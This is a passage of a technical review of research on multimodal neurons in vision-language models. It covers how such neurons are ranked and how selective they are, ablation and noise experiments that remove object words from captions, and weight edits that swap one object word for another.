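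This solves the problem of split nouns but is less precise. The formula uses activations at the last token of the input, before the assistant has written anything, and compares them with a blend of the whole caption. Pan and colleagues instead measure activations just before the noun. If "cat" is the third word of the caption, the neurons that produce it may still be inactive when HONES measures them.

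### Which ranking finds the neurons that matter

Silencing the chosen neurons and observing the output avoids the bias of top-token similarity. Schwettmann and colleagues tested the gradient score this way. Silencing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of those in GPT-J, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it largely unaffected.

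Wang and colleagues compared rankings of neurons by silencing the top 1% under each, about 3,500 neurons in LLaVA 1.5, and measuring how far performance fell compared with the intact model. They built a set of 12,000 photographs, each with human-written questions, captions and transcriptions of any text in the scene. They used 7,000 of the photographs to choose neurons and 3,000 to test the choice. The figures below are for answering questions about images.

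| Ranking | Fall in LLaVA 1.5 (%) | Fall in Qwen2.5-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.85 | 2.45 |
| Mean activation | 6.82 | 22.05 |
| Direct score | 7.40 | 9.80 |
| Change in the answer's probability | 16.50 | 19.40 |
| Replacing activations in groups of neurons | 18.00 | 20.05 |
| Gradient-based | 20.80 | 24.50 |
| HONES | 27.30 | 36.50 |

On this test the direct score does far better than chance but falls well short of QRNCA, a gradient-based ranking that differs in detail from the score of Schwettmann and colleagues. The direct score is barely better than activation alone in LLaVA and much worse in Qwen2.5-VL. On SBU photographs, by contrast, activation alone had the lowest BERTScore in two of the three assistants. Both results can hold if the neurons that promote a fitting word are often not the ones the answer depends on.

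The captioning results are similar, with smaller gaps. A version of HONES without the attention-head step, which should be close to an averaged direct score, lowered LLaVA's caption quality by 6.2%, compared with 11.9% for mean activation and 19.8% for the full method. Random neurons lowered it by 2.3%. In Qwen2.5-VL, the version without the attention-head step and mean activation were nearly equal, at 10.5% and 9.9%, and the full method reached 24.8%. Caption quality is measured with BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words that a caption shares with human ones, so the score can drop when the phrasing changes even if every object word remains.

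The paper's figures for reading text in images are less trustworthy. The three rankings based on activation have identical results in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL (10.40, 15.50 and −1.87), which is unlikely for two different models. This looks like a copying mistake, and it also affects the paper's averages over the four tasks.

A large fall in performance doesn't necessarily mean that a ranking is useful for editing one word. Silencing neurons that the model needs for grammar would hurt every answer, so a ranking would score well on the test for finding them. The test also silences thousands of neurons chosen for a whole task, whereas Pan and colleagues changed about five neurons chosen for a single noun. The direct score could be poor at choosing neurons for a whole task and adequate for a single noun. A swap changes what a neuron writes, and that change reaches the word along the direct path that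 the score measures. Missing the indirect paths should matter more for a removal, which aims to take away whatever supports the word. These papers don't include the decisive comparison, which would be to silence or edit the top five neurons for the same noun under each ranking.

Wang and colleagues also tried strengthening neurons instead of silencing them. They left the model's weights unchanged and learned a multiplier for the activation of each neuron in the most influential group for a task, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. LLaVA's BLEU-4 score for captions rose from 0.129 to 0.141, while multipliers learned for random neurons gave 0.126. On photographs from another collection, Flickr30k, the multipliers for the influential neurons raised the score only from 0.097 to 0.099, which is within the reported spread. Relearning them on a fifth of the new samples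 raised it to 0.106. The gains are small, but they add a different kind of evidence that the ranking finds neurons with some influence on captions.

Wang and colleagues split the top 1% of neurons for each task by whether other tasks shared them, then silenced each group separately. Silencing shared neurons usually did more damage than silencing neurons specific to one task, especially if question answering was among the tasks that shared them. For captioning, the most damaging group was at first the one shared with reading text. All the photographs contained writing, however, and when the researchers removed it, the most damaging group became the one shared with question answering. A neuron's rank thus depends on the photographs used to compute it, and a neuron that scores high for captions often also contributes when the assistant answers questions.

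## Whether the neurons serve one concept only

A weight edit changes a neuron for every later image, so its side effects depend on what else the neuron does. A neuron is selective if it serves only one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of a neuron for "blue". Its activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing that activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

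A neuron can serve several concepts by being active for all of them or by promoting words for all of them. Being active for several concepts matters more for a weight edit, because a new write vector has no effect where the neuron is inactive. If a neuron promotes both "cat" and "tax" but is active only when the model is about to write "cat", rewriting it to promote "monkey" would not affect texts about tax. If another neuron promotes only "cat" but is also active in descriptions of dogs, the same edit would promote "monkey" in those descriptions too.

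### A score with a built-in gap

Pan and colleagues measured selectivity, which they call specificity, with their contribution score (activation times the match between write vector and word). They took the highest-scoring neuron from each of $n$ images, computed its score for each token in a set $T$ of $m$ tokens, and averaged:

$$S@m = \frac{1}{n \cdot m} \sum_{(l,i)} \sum_{t \in T} s_{i,t}^{l}$$

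They did this for a set of related tokens, which the neuron promotes most, and a set of random tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary.

| Tokens scored (m) | LLaVA, related | LLaVA, random | InstructBLIP, related | InstructBLIP, random | mPLUG-Owl2, related | mPLUG-Owl2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.549 | 0.018 | 2.504 | 0.005 | 1.949 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 2.920 | 0.012 | 2.133 | 0.007 | 1.637 | 0.003 |
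| 10 | 2.333 | 0.014 | 1.774 | 0.008 | 1.295 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.467 | 0.003 | 0.355 | 0.002 | 0.259 | 0.001 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the neurons are specific because, in LLaVA, the top related token scores about 200 times as much as a random one. But almost any neuron would show such a gap, because the related tokens were chosen for their high scores. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 2 has a match of 1.5 with "dog", 1.4 with "tax" and 1.3 with "violin", and about 0 with everything else. The scores of these three tokens (activation times match) average 2.8, while those of random tokens average about 0, so the neuron does well on this test even though it promotes three unrelated words.

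The test also holds the activation fixed, because $S@m$ compares different words for the same neuron in the same photograph. The first version of *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) described a specific neuron as one that scores high only when the model encodes the visual features of a particular concept. Checking that would require photographs of other things.

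The last row of the table looks like a mistake. In all six columns, the value for 50 tokens is the value for 10 tokens divided by five. For LLaVA's related tokens, the first 10 scores and all 50 both add up to about 23.3, so tokens 11 to 50 would have to add nothing, although tokens 6 to 10 average about 1.75 each. Pan and colleagues probably scored only ten tokens and divided the total by 50. They kept each neuron's ten most promoted tokens for their similarity test and may have reused that list here. The same pattern appears in the 2023 version. The instructions for the code that Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) released as *MM Neurons* explain how to find the neurons but not how to compute this score, so the cause is hard to check.

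A better test in the same paper uses the nouns of a single caption. Pan and colleagues took the top neuron for each noun and computed its score for the other nouns too, scaling the scores so that the largest is 1. In LLaVA's description of a hotel lobby, the eight neurons score between 0.14 and 1.00 for their own nouns and at most 0.03 for any other. One neuron comes close to failing this test. In a description of a man at a computer with a keyboard on his lap, the top neuron for "lap" scores 0.25 for "lap", 0.17 for "computer" and 0.07 for "keyboard", perhaps because it also serves "laptop".

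This is a mild test, however, because the nouns in a caption are rarely alternatives to one another. A neuron that contributes equally to "cat" and "dog" would look selective in a caption with a cat, a hat and a table. This may have happened with L27.U2461, LLaVA's top neuron for "cat" in a photograph of a cat in a birthday hat. It scores 0.57 for "cat" and no more than 0.04 for the other nouns. But the paper's opening figure lists the same neuron first for a photograph of a dog, and the words it promotes most are "dog", "dogs" and "Dog". The paper has copying errors elsewhere, so this could be another. If both listings are right, replacing "cat" in the caption of the cat photograph means editing a neuron that mainly promotes "dog".

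### The same word in other photographs

An edit computed from one photograph can work on others only if the same neurons produce the word for those photographs. Pan and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The easier test is to shuffle the image tokens. The published examples list LLaVA's top four neurons for each of 24 nouns in five photographs, and 88 of these 96 neurons are the same before and after shuffling. Shuffling is a small disturbance, because the encoder has already processed the image and each token keeps its content. In the two photographs whose captions did not change, 39 of 40 neurons stayed the same.

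The largest change shows that the ranking also depends on the words before the noun. LLaVA first described a girl "standing in a doorway" of a building with a brick wall. After the shuffle, it described her in front of a stone wall "with a doorway", and only one of the original top four neurons for "doorway" stayed in the top four. One of the new neurons, L29.U2530, also ranks in the top four for "wall", which appears shortly before "doorway" in the new caption.

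In a harder test, Pan and colleagues compared different photographs of the same concept. For each of 12 common nouns, including "cat", "dog", "beach" and "sky", they chose five images and counted how many neurons ranked in the top 100 for all five. The share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. The gradient score mainly gave shares under 10% in LLaVA, 30% in InstructBLIP and 20% in mPLUG-Owl2.

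These shares are far above chance, since two random selections of 100 neurons from half a million would almost never have a neuron in common. But the overlap doesn't show that the neurons serve one concept only, because a neuron that is active before every noun would appear in all five lists for "cat" and also in all five for "sky". Pan and colleagues don't report a comparison of five photographs of five different things, which would show how much of the overlap comes from such neurons.

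For an edit computed from one image, the relevant overlap is between that image and one other, which should be higher than the overlap among five. If every neuron in the first image's list were equally likely to reappear in each of the other four, an overlap of 20% among all five would mean a chance of about 67% per image, and an overlap of 40% would mean about 80%. Real neurons vary, so the average chance is lower. These figures also describe the top 100 neurons, while Pan and colleagues usually edited five, and the top five may be more or less stable than the rest.

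Nouns in the published lists differ widely in how consistently they have the same top neuron across photographs. L28.U11440 is LLaVA's top neuron for "flowers" in three photographs: a tree in blossom, a plant in a greenhouse and a book cover. An edit to "flowers" computed from any one of them would change the top neuron in the other two. "Table" is much less stable. Its top neuron in the photograph of the birthday cat, L26.U2641, is not among the top five for "table" in a photograph of a figurine. An edit computed from the figurine photograph would leave that neuron unchanged, so LLaVA might well still describe the cat as sitting on a table.

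### Rows to set aside

The most detailed evidence on what individual neurons do is an appendix table by Pan and colleagues that lists the top five neurons for each noun in three photographs. Some rows are wrong and could be mistaken for evidence that neurons serve several concepts.

The InstructBLIP rows for the red motorcycle are copies of LLaVA's, as their layer numbers show. Some of the neuron numbers are also impossible. For example, L30.U13327 cannot exist in InstructBLIP, because its language model has the same design as the smaller LLaVA 1.5's, where Xu and colleagues counted 11,008 neurons per layer. The scores listed for InstructBLIP's "ocean" are identical to LLaVA's scores for "beach" to the third decimal.

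The mPLUG-Owl2 error is easier to mistake for evidence that one neuron serves two concepts. The same five neurons, with the same scores, appear for "grass" in the motorcycle photograph and for "man" in the figurine photograph. But one list shows L27.U5003 promoting "grass" and "ass", while the other shows it promoting "man" and "Man". A neuron's write vector determines which words it promotes and does not change between photographs, so at least one of the lists must be wrong.

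### Neurons shared by several concepts

The remaining rows contain real difficulties. Some neurons contribute to several concepts, and others seem to be tied to a piece of a word. The table below has examples of both.

| Assistant | Neuron | Ranked in the top five for | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | L25.U11735 | motorcycle | motor, tennis, hockey, basketball, football |
| LLaVA | L17.U2406 | dog | animal, Animal, animals, dogs |
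| LLaVA | L23.U1705 | model, table | mini, model, models |
| InstructBLIP | L22.U7930 | plant, tree | plant, plants, gard |
| InstructBLIP | L28.U7071 | pitcher | pitch, ML, itch, baseball |
| InstructBLIP | L27.U1255 | knife | kn, Kn, Bla, Knight |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | L27.U2163 | knife | kn, Kn, Knight, cheval |
| LLaVA | L30.U1365 | grass | la, La, wn |

L25.U11735 seems to be a neuron for sports, and "motor" may be on its list as the start of "motorsport". It ranked third for "motorcycle" in the photograph of a motorcycle parked near a beach, which showed no sport. If it is also active in photographs of tennis matches, an edit that turns motorcycles into boats would push the model towards "boat" there too.

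The "animal" neuron covers a wider category than the word it helped produce, so editing it to change "dog" to "mouse" could also affect descriptions of horses and cows. Such broad neurons seem to be common. L30.U6814 is LLaVA's top neuron for "hotel" in the lobby photograph and its second for "room" in a photograph of cheering men. For an image of a plate of food, L23.U8551 ranks in the top four for "plate", "meat" and "vegetables".

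The same neuron can also matter for two words in one caption. LLaVA described the figurine as "possibly a toy or a model" on "possibly a table or a grassy area". The highest-ranked neuron for "table" was L23.U1705, which promotes "mini" and "model". It scored 0.458, just ahead of a neuron that promotes "tables" and "table", which scored 0.429. L23.U1705 also ranked second for "model", with a score of 1.705. Replacing "table" by editing its top five neurons would therefore rewrite an important neuron for "model", a word that the edit should leave alone.

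### Neurons tied to a piece of a word

The other difficulty is that Pan and colleagues score a noun that is split into pieces by its first piece, such as "to" for "toy". Captions in Xu and colleagues' paper show that LLaVA 1.5 splits "knife" into "kn" and "ife", and "fence" into "f" and "ence". The top neurons for "knife" in both InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 promote "kn" and "Knight".

The clearest case is in LLaVA, where "fence" and "fists", nouns from different photographs, have three of their top four neurons in common, in the same order. The two words have little in common except their first letter, and "fists" probably begins with the same token, "f". For "flytrap", one of the top neurons promotes "F", along with the Russian letter for the same sound and the Japanese character for "fu", so it seems to serve a letter or a sound.

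Such neurons can still matter for the caption. The model has to write "kn" before "ife", so a neuron that promotes "kn" makes "knife" more likely. But it would also make "knight", "knee" and "knob" more likely whenever it is active. Pan and colleagues don't report activations for captions about knights, so the lists aren't enough to tell how far an edit to "knife" would spread.

A neuron may also promote pieces of a word related to its concept. The neuron for "grass" that promotes "la" and "wn" can be mistaken for a spelling neuron, but the pieces form "lawn". The second-ranked neuron for "beach" promotes "be" and "aches", which form "beaches". Conversely, a neuron that promotes a recognisable word may have the wrong meaning. The InstructBLIP caption with "pitcher" describes a pitcher plant, but the top neuron for the word also promotes "baseball".

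Scoring every piece of a noun instead of only the first would lower the ranking of neurons for "to" and "f". But no change to the scoring would help with a neuron that really does contribute to both plates and vegetables, because the sharing is in the model's weights. An editor would have to avoid that neuron, limit the edit to certain contexts, or work with finer units than neurons, such as sparse autoencoder features.

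### How common sharing is

Research from 2025 and 2026 finds neurons that serve several concepts in the encoders and language models that make up these assistants, but what share of neurons do this is still unclear. Xu and colleagues examined the 50 samples that activated each neuron most in LLaVA 1.5. One neuron responded to aeroplanes and airports, in both the picture and the text, and another responded to doughnuts and carrots. They did not count how many neurons serve one concept and how many serve several, and they point out that the two types are hard to separate, since "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or one, aviation. Someone who wants to change only how the assistant describes aeroplanes would have to treat them as two.

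Looking only at the strongest activations probably makes neurons seem more selective than they are. A neuron whose 50 strongest responses are all to lamps may respond at half that strength to many other things, and editing its write vector would affect how the model processes those things too.

The language models inside these assistants start out as text-only models, in which neurons commonly serve several concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split each neuron's activations into separate meanings and explained each meaning on its own. These explanations predicted the activations significantly better than those from methods that summarise a neuron in one pass. Neurons with several meanings may partly explain why the one-sentence explanations in Xu and colleagues' work predicted activations so poorly.

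Neurons in image encoders have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that are active for both mobile phones and rulers. It also introduces a score that could replace $S@m$. The score measures the similarity between the images that activate a neuron, with more weight on those that activate it strongly. Unlike $S@m$, it therefore takes into account what makes the neuron active. The original neurons scored significantly lower than units from a sparse autoencoder. This result does not necessarily apply to the neurons Pan and colleagues edited, because those are in the language model and they chose them for their effect on a word.

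Another option is to fix the categories before looking at any unit. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) did this for the image encoder of a model designed to arrange its units as the brain does. It measured each preference as d′, the gap between a unit's average responses to two groups of images divided by the spread of its responses. The face units had a d′ of 0.36, the word units 0.19 and the object units 0.14. All three preferences were statistically clear but small. With bell-shaped responses, a d′ of 0.36 means that a random face would produce a stronger response than a random other image about 60% of the time. This is a much weaker preference than the 200-fold gap that Pan and colleagues report, partly because a unit can do badly on this test.

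The strictest test in this group used models that process sound. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes neurons linked to tasks such as recognising a speaker's emotion or an animal's call. The researchers silenced growing numbers of the neurons linked to one task and compared the drop in performance on that task with the drop on unrelated tasks. In 10 of 12 cases, performance fell on the task itself before it fell on any unrelated task. The two exceptions came from the same model.

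They also repeated the selection with synonyms, such as "furious" for an angry speaker. This picked out largely the same neurons, and silencing them had nearly the same effect, so the neurons follow the emotion rather than the word "angry". The same test for images would have the assistant call the cat a "kitten" or a "feline" and check whether the same neurons rank highest. If a caption said "blade" instead of "knife", a neuron for "kn" would drop out of the list, while a neuron for the object would stay. The audio result applies to whole sets of neurons, though, and a set can be selective even if many of its members are not.

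## Removing an object word by disrupting its neurons

If a set of neurons produces the word "tree", interfering with them should make "tree" disappear from the description. Researchers have interfered with such neurons by setting their activations to zero and by adding random noise to their activations or write vectors. A milder option is to scale the activations down. Many of these neurons also help produce other words, and each method affects those words differently.

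### What happens to a neuron's other words

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes everything it writes at that position, which lowers the scores of the words it was promoting and raises those of the words it was suppressing. In InstructBLIP's caption "a pitcher plant hanging from a tree", neuron L22.U7930 scored 3.1 for "plant" and 1.8 for "tree". Silencing it throughout the caption to remove "tree" would therefore lower the score of "plant" even more. Silencing it only at the token just before "tree" would not affect "plant", but the editor would have to know in advance where "tree" will appear.

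Halving the activation would lower each word's score by half as much, about 1.6 points for "plant" and 0.9 for "tree". That can be enough to remove a word with a small lead over the runner-up.

Adding random noise to a write vector, unlike removing the vector, keeps the original push towards "tree" and also pushes every word in the vocabulary up or down at random. The toy model from the first section shows the difference. Its neuron A has an activation of 3 and a write vector of (0.5, 0).

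| Change to neuron A | "cat" | "monkey" | "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation halved | 5.5 | 5.75 | 0.25 |
| Activation set to zero | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Noise of (−0.4, 0.3) added to write vector | 5.5 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Noise of (0.4, −0.3) added to write vector | 8.5 | 5.9 | −2.6 |

Adding one noise vector raises the score of "monkey" above that of "cat", while adding the negative of that vector increases the lead of "cat". In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the noise will probably raise some unrelated token's score enough by chance to overtake "cat". So when noise removes a word, the neuron may still support that word, but another token now scores higher.

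Adding noise to a neuron's write vector changes its output by the noise multiplied by the neuron's activation. The noise therefore has no effect when the neuron is inactive, which matters for the choice of control neurons.

### Silencing thousands of neurons in GPT-J

When Schwettmann and colleagues silenced the neurons with the highest gradient scores in GPT-J, the probability of the caption's first noun fell sharply. A lower probability doesn't reveal what the model writes instead, so the team also generated new captions after silencing between 50 and 6,400 neurons. Their *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) lists the results for eight captions, including these four:

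| Original caption | 50 silenced | 400 silenced | 6,400 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a dog and a cat | a lion and a lioness | a tiger |
| the facade of the cathedral | the facade of the church | the exterior of the church | the exterior |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak on a lake | a girl in the water |
| a man standing on a rock in the sea | unchanged | a kite soaring above the waves | a helicopter flying over the sea |

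Silencing 50 neurons left the first noun in all eight captions, and by 3,200 neurons it was gone from all eight. Between those counts, "dog" disappeared with 100 neurons silenced, came back with 200 and disappeared again with 400. Silencing 6,400 random neurons left the wording of seven captions unchanged and shortened the eighth from "the facade of the cathedral" to "the facade".

The captions stayed grammatical even with 6,400 neurons silenced, and the replacement word was often close in meaning to the original. "Dog" became "lion" and then "tiger", so the information that the picture showed an animal must have reached the caption by another path.

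The team used BERTScore to compare each new caption with the original. Disrupting the top-ranked neurons lowered the score much more than disrupting random ones, but the measure is imprecise. "The soldiers" still scored 0.46 against "a man and his horse", while the harmless rewording of "a man surfing on a wave" as "a surfer riding a wave" lowered the score by 0.16.

### Noise on five neurons

Pan and colleagues disrupted far fewer neurons but changed each one much more. For each noun in a LLaVA caption, they took the five neurons with the highest contribution scores and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their write vectors. Each write vector has 5,120 entries, so the noise added to it has a length of about 36. Weights in models of this kind are usually a few hundredths or smaller, so the noise was probably much larger than the original write vectors.

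Their main example is a photograph that LLaVA described as "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". The noise had a different effect for each noun:

- **Leaves:** the caption no longer mentioned leaves. It described a tree with spread-out branches, but it also placed the scene in Homosassa, Florida, and lost the sky.
- **Sky:** the caption no longer mentioned the sky. It described a tree with leaves, "possibly a palm tree", and lost the branches.
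- **Tree:** the model wrote about "a Hamon's Garden" and then repeated itself.
- **Branches:** the model produced an endless string of word fragments.
- **Five random neurons:** the caption didn't change.

Pan and colleagues accurately describe the results for "leaves" and "sky" as fluent output without the target word. But each caption also lost a second object and gained details that the original caption did not mention.

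The paper's appendix has four more photographs with 18 more nouns, for a total of 22. The noise removed 18 of the 22 target words. "Building", "village", "street" and one "tree" remained. In four of the 18 removals, the text was broken or stuck in a loop. The other 14, or 64% of the 22 attempts, were readable captions without the target word. Only three of those 14 kept every other noun on the paper's list for that photograph. The best case was "background", where LLaVA put the tree "in front of" the building.

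Adding noise to five neurons sometimes destroyed the text in this test, whereas silencing 6,400 neurons in GPT-J left its captions fluent. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the type of intervention, because silencing only removes a neuron's contribution, while noise adds a large, meaningless one.

### Neurons that respond to the missing object

Sato and Takagi's two-stage filter compares MiniGPT-4's activations for a photograph with those for a copy without the object. They took the photographs from MS COCO, a large collection in which people have marked and labelled the objects.

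A photograph qualified only if the original's caption named the object, the altered copy's caption did not, and the erasure removed nothing else. The researchers then filtered the neurons.

1. They recorded every neuron's activation at each of the model's 64 image tokens, for both versions of the photograph. A neuron passed if its activation in the original exceeded its activation in the altered copy by more than a threshold at one or more image tokens. The thresholds they list range from 0.8 to 2.5.
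2. They multiplied each remaining neuron's activation by the gradient of the object word's logit, and kept the neuron if the product exceeded a second threshold at one or more image tokens. The listed values range from 0 to 0.002.

Because the researchers set both thresholds by hand, someone else applying the method might choose different neurons.

The researchers tested the neurons by adding random noise to their activations at all image tokens and generating new captions. The noise had a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120, with ten random draws at each level. Even the lowest level is at least 16 times the listed thresholds, so the neurons were far outside their normal range. Unlike noise on a write vector, this noise changes only the size and sign of what a neuron writes, not the line it writes along. A neuron for "bear" would push strongly towards "bear" at some image tokens and strongly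 away from it at others.

They measured how often the object's name disappeared from captions of photographs showing that object, and how often captions of photographs showing other objects still named those objects. Without noise, the first rate would be 0 and the second 1, because every original caption named the object in its photograph. For comparison, they also selected the same number of neurons using each of the two older scores, averaged over the image tokens.

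| Neurons chosen by | Target word gone | Other objects still named | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.560 |
| Direct contribution score | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.554 |
| Two-stage filter | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.734 |

The third column allows a rough correction for general damage. With the two-stage neurons, the target word disappeared 77% of the time, but the names of other objects also disappeared 30% of the time under the same noise. The difference, 47 percentage points, is a fairer estimate of the specific effect. The same calculation gives 12 points for the gradient score and 11 for the direct score.

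The low figure for the direct score is weak evidence against the neurons Pan and colleagues selected, because they scored neurons at the last token, not at the image tokens.

The two-stage method also trades off removing the word against preserving the rest of the description. For "bear", raising the noise from 40 to 120 increased removals from 11% to 79%, while the share of other objects still named fell from 77% to 61%.

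The scoring only checks whether a word is present, so it gives odd results when the generated text becomes incoherent. Disrupting the neurons that the gradient score selected for "bear" produced a long run of the letter R, which counts as a successful removal. Disrupting those it selected for "bed" made the model repeat "Bed Bath and", which counts as a failure because the string contains "bed".

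To check the quality of the text, Sato and Takagi compared each noisy caption with the model's caption for the photograph with the object erased. This is a good standard because a perfect removal would make the model describe the scene as if the object were absent. Disrupting the neurons chosen by the direct score produced captions that matched this standard as well as disrupting the two-stage neurons did (a BERTScore of 0.897 for both), although it removed the target word only half as often. The similarity measures evidently depend little on whether the caption still mentions the object.

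In the example captions at the middle noise level, a bedroom became a room with a wooden floor and a large window, which is close to an ideal removal. The bear on a rocky outcropping became "a large, dark-haired man" in the same place, and a giraffe became a mother holding a baby. In the pizza example, the model got stuck repeating "cut up". Even the better removals often replaced the object with another one.

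### From a missing word to a neuron that carries the concept

All three teams take the disappearance of a word as evidence that the disrupted neurons carry the concept, or at least have a causal role in expressing it. The stronger conclusion needs four premises:

1. Disrupting the neurons makes the word disappear.
2. The word disappears because the neurons stop doing their normal job, and not because the disruption damages the model in general.
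3. Disrupting other neurons that are equally active would not have the same effect.
4. What disappears is the concept, and not only one word for it.

The experiments support the first premise in most cases. The exceptions are hard to interpret because a failed removal is weak evidence that a neuron is irrelevant when the model has redundant ways to produce a word. When "building" still appeared despite the noise, other neurons or attention may have supplied it, so the five neurons could still be part of what normally produces it. Redundancy also explains how GPT-J could keep every first noun after losing its 50 top-scoring neurons.

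General damage is a more serious problem. If noise turns a caption into word fragments, "branches" disappears along with everything else, so the result shouldn't count as evidence of a specific effect on that word. The GPT-J experiment provides stronger evidence because its captions remained grammatical, but it silenced thousands of neurons chosen for their influence on one noun. A set that large could include many neurons that help with nouns in general.

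The random controls do little to support the third premise. In the LLaVA test, Pan and colleagues drew five neurons at random from more than half a million. Most neurons are probably close to inactive at any given token, so adding noise to their write vectors would change almost nothing. The top-scoring neurons are active by construction, because activation is one of the two factors in the score. A fair control would use neurons that are just as active before the noun but don't match it. The GPT-J control is somewhat better because it used equal numbers of neurons from the same layers, but it didn't match them for activation either.

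The published LLaVA captions happen to contain a better control, because each noun can serve as a control for the others in the same photograph. The neurons for "sky", for example, are active and high-scoring but should have nothing to do with "leaves". In the 18 readable captions, the noise removed the target noun 14 times (78%) and the other listed nouns in 22 of 62 cases (35%). So the noise has an effect specific to the target noun, similar in size to the one in MiniGPT-4. The sample is tiny, though, and some of the 35% is only rewording, since a change early in a caption alters everything after it.

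The fourth premise fails in several of the clearest removals. Disrupting the neurons for "man" made LLaVA write "a person hanging from a tree branch", and disrupting those for "field" gave "a lush green countryside". The words disappeared, but the model still described what they referred to. One would expect this from neurons chosen for promoting a particular token. A separate test on GPT-J gives better evidence about concepts. For each of ten image categories, Schwettmann and colleagues collected the 20 readable neurons that most often scored high, and measured them on new photographs from all ten categories. Each group was most active on its own category, which links the neurons to what the picture shows without relying on disruption.

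### Finding a fact and editing it

Even if all four premises held, it wouldn't follow that the neurons carrying a concept are the best ones to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on facts in GPT-J, with no images involved. They took 652 facts that the model knew, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name in the input, restores the original values in a few layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability comes back. They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

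Tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, their correlation was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, the closest parallel to removing an object word. They expected a fact's location to matter more for erasure, but knowing it hardly helped. Across all their editing tasks and methods, the tracing result explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success. They suggest this is because layers add to a shared running state, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed.

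A successful edit to multimodal neurons is therefore weak evidence about where the model normally keeps a concept. Silencing is the most informative of these operations because it can't add a new signal that overrides the old one, whereas noise can and a swap is meant to. A swap also replaces the neuron's write vector, so whether the neuron originally promoted "cat" may matter less than how active it is just before the word. Rewriting five very active neurons that never promoted "cat" might work about as well, but Pan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

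The parallel is limited because Hase and colleagues edited whole layers in two text models, using short factual prompts, and they caution against applying their conclusions beyond that setting. Choosing five neurons out of half a million is much more specific than choosing one layer out of 28, and location could matter more at that scale.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, partly confirmed and partly qualified the result. They fine-tuned only selected parts of three text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used the same number of parameters for most of the selection methods. Edits to parts selected by their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The edits held up better when they selected the feed-forward layers that look up a fact and add it to the running state. The old answer was then harder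 to recover through multiple-choice questions, and retraining on half of the edited facts brought back less of the other half.

Their explanation is that output-based methods tend to find the parts that turn a fact into an answer, while the fact itself stays in the model for other parts to use. The contribution score is also output-based, since it measures what a neuron adds to a word's logit at the last token. If the same explanation applies to images, disrupting the neurons it finds for "man" should leave the model able to describe the man in other words, which fits LLaVA's switch to "person". The two-stage filter uses the image tokens, which are probably closer to where the model recognises the object, so it might remove more than the word. A multiple-choice question about the removed object could test this, but all three teams judged their removals only by the captions.

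## Swapping one object word for another by rewriting neuron weights

Adding random noise to five write vectors sometimes left a readable caption without the target word, and sometimes produced word fragments. The readable captions led Pan and colleagues to replace the noise with a change computed to favour a particular new word. They chose the neurons in the same way and altered the same weights. To replace "cat" with "monkey" in LLaVA, they rewrote five write vectors, which contain 25,600 of the language model's 13 billion parameters.

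### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm needs a source token ("cat"), a target token ("monkey"), the neurons with the highest contribution scores for the source, the unembedding matrix and three settings. For most images, Pan and colleagues used the top five neurons, a penalty weight of 4, a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps. They don't list the images that needed something else. The algorithm then handles the neurons one at a time:

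1. Find the neuron's layer and its number within the layer.
2. Take its activation $o$ at the token just before "cat", recorded while the model wrote the original caption.
3. Copy its write vector $w$.
4. Take the unembedding vectors of the two words, $u_{\text{cat}}$ and $u_{\text{monkey}}$.
5. Create a change $\Delta w$ with every entry set to 0, so that the edited write vector is $w' = w + \Delta w$.
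6. Compute a loss, a number that is lower the better the edit:

$$\text{loss} = o\,(w' \cdot u_{\text{cat}} - w' \cdot u_{\text{monkey}}) + \beta\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert$$

7. Lower the loss by gradient descent. At each of the 1,000 steps, work out how the loss responds to each entry of $\Delta w$ and move every entry slightly in the direction that reduces it.
8. Add the final $\Delta w$ to the neuron's write vector in the model, and go on to the next neuron.

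The part of the loss in brackets, times $o$, is the edited neuron's contribution score for "cat" minus its score for "monkey". Lowering this difference raises the neuron's score for "monkey" relative to "cat". The other part is the penalty weight $\beta$ times the length of the change. Pan and colleagues included this penalty to keep the edit small enough not to affect other words.

Once the activation is recorded, the algorithm never runs the model again, which is why Pan and colleagues say the method is fast and takes little compute. But the loss doesn't depend on the caption or on how far "cat" leads "monkey" in the model's final scores, so the procedure has no signal to stop once "monkey" is ahead. The loss also treats each neuron as if the other four stayed the same.

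### What the printed loss rewards

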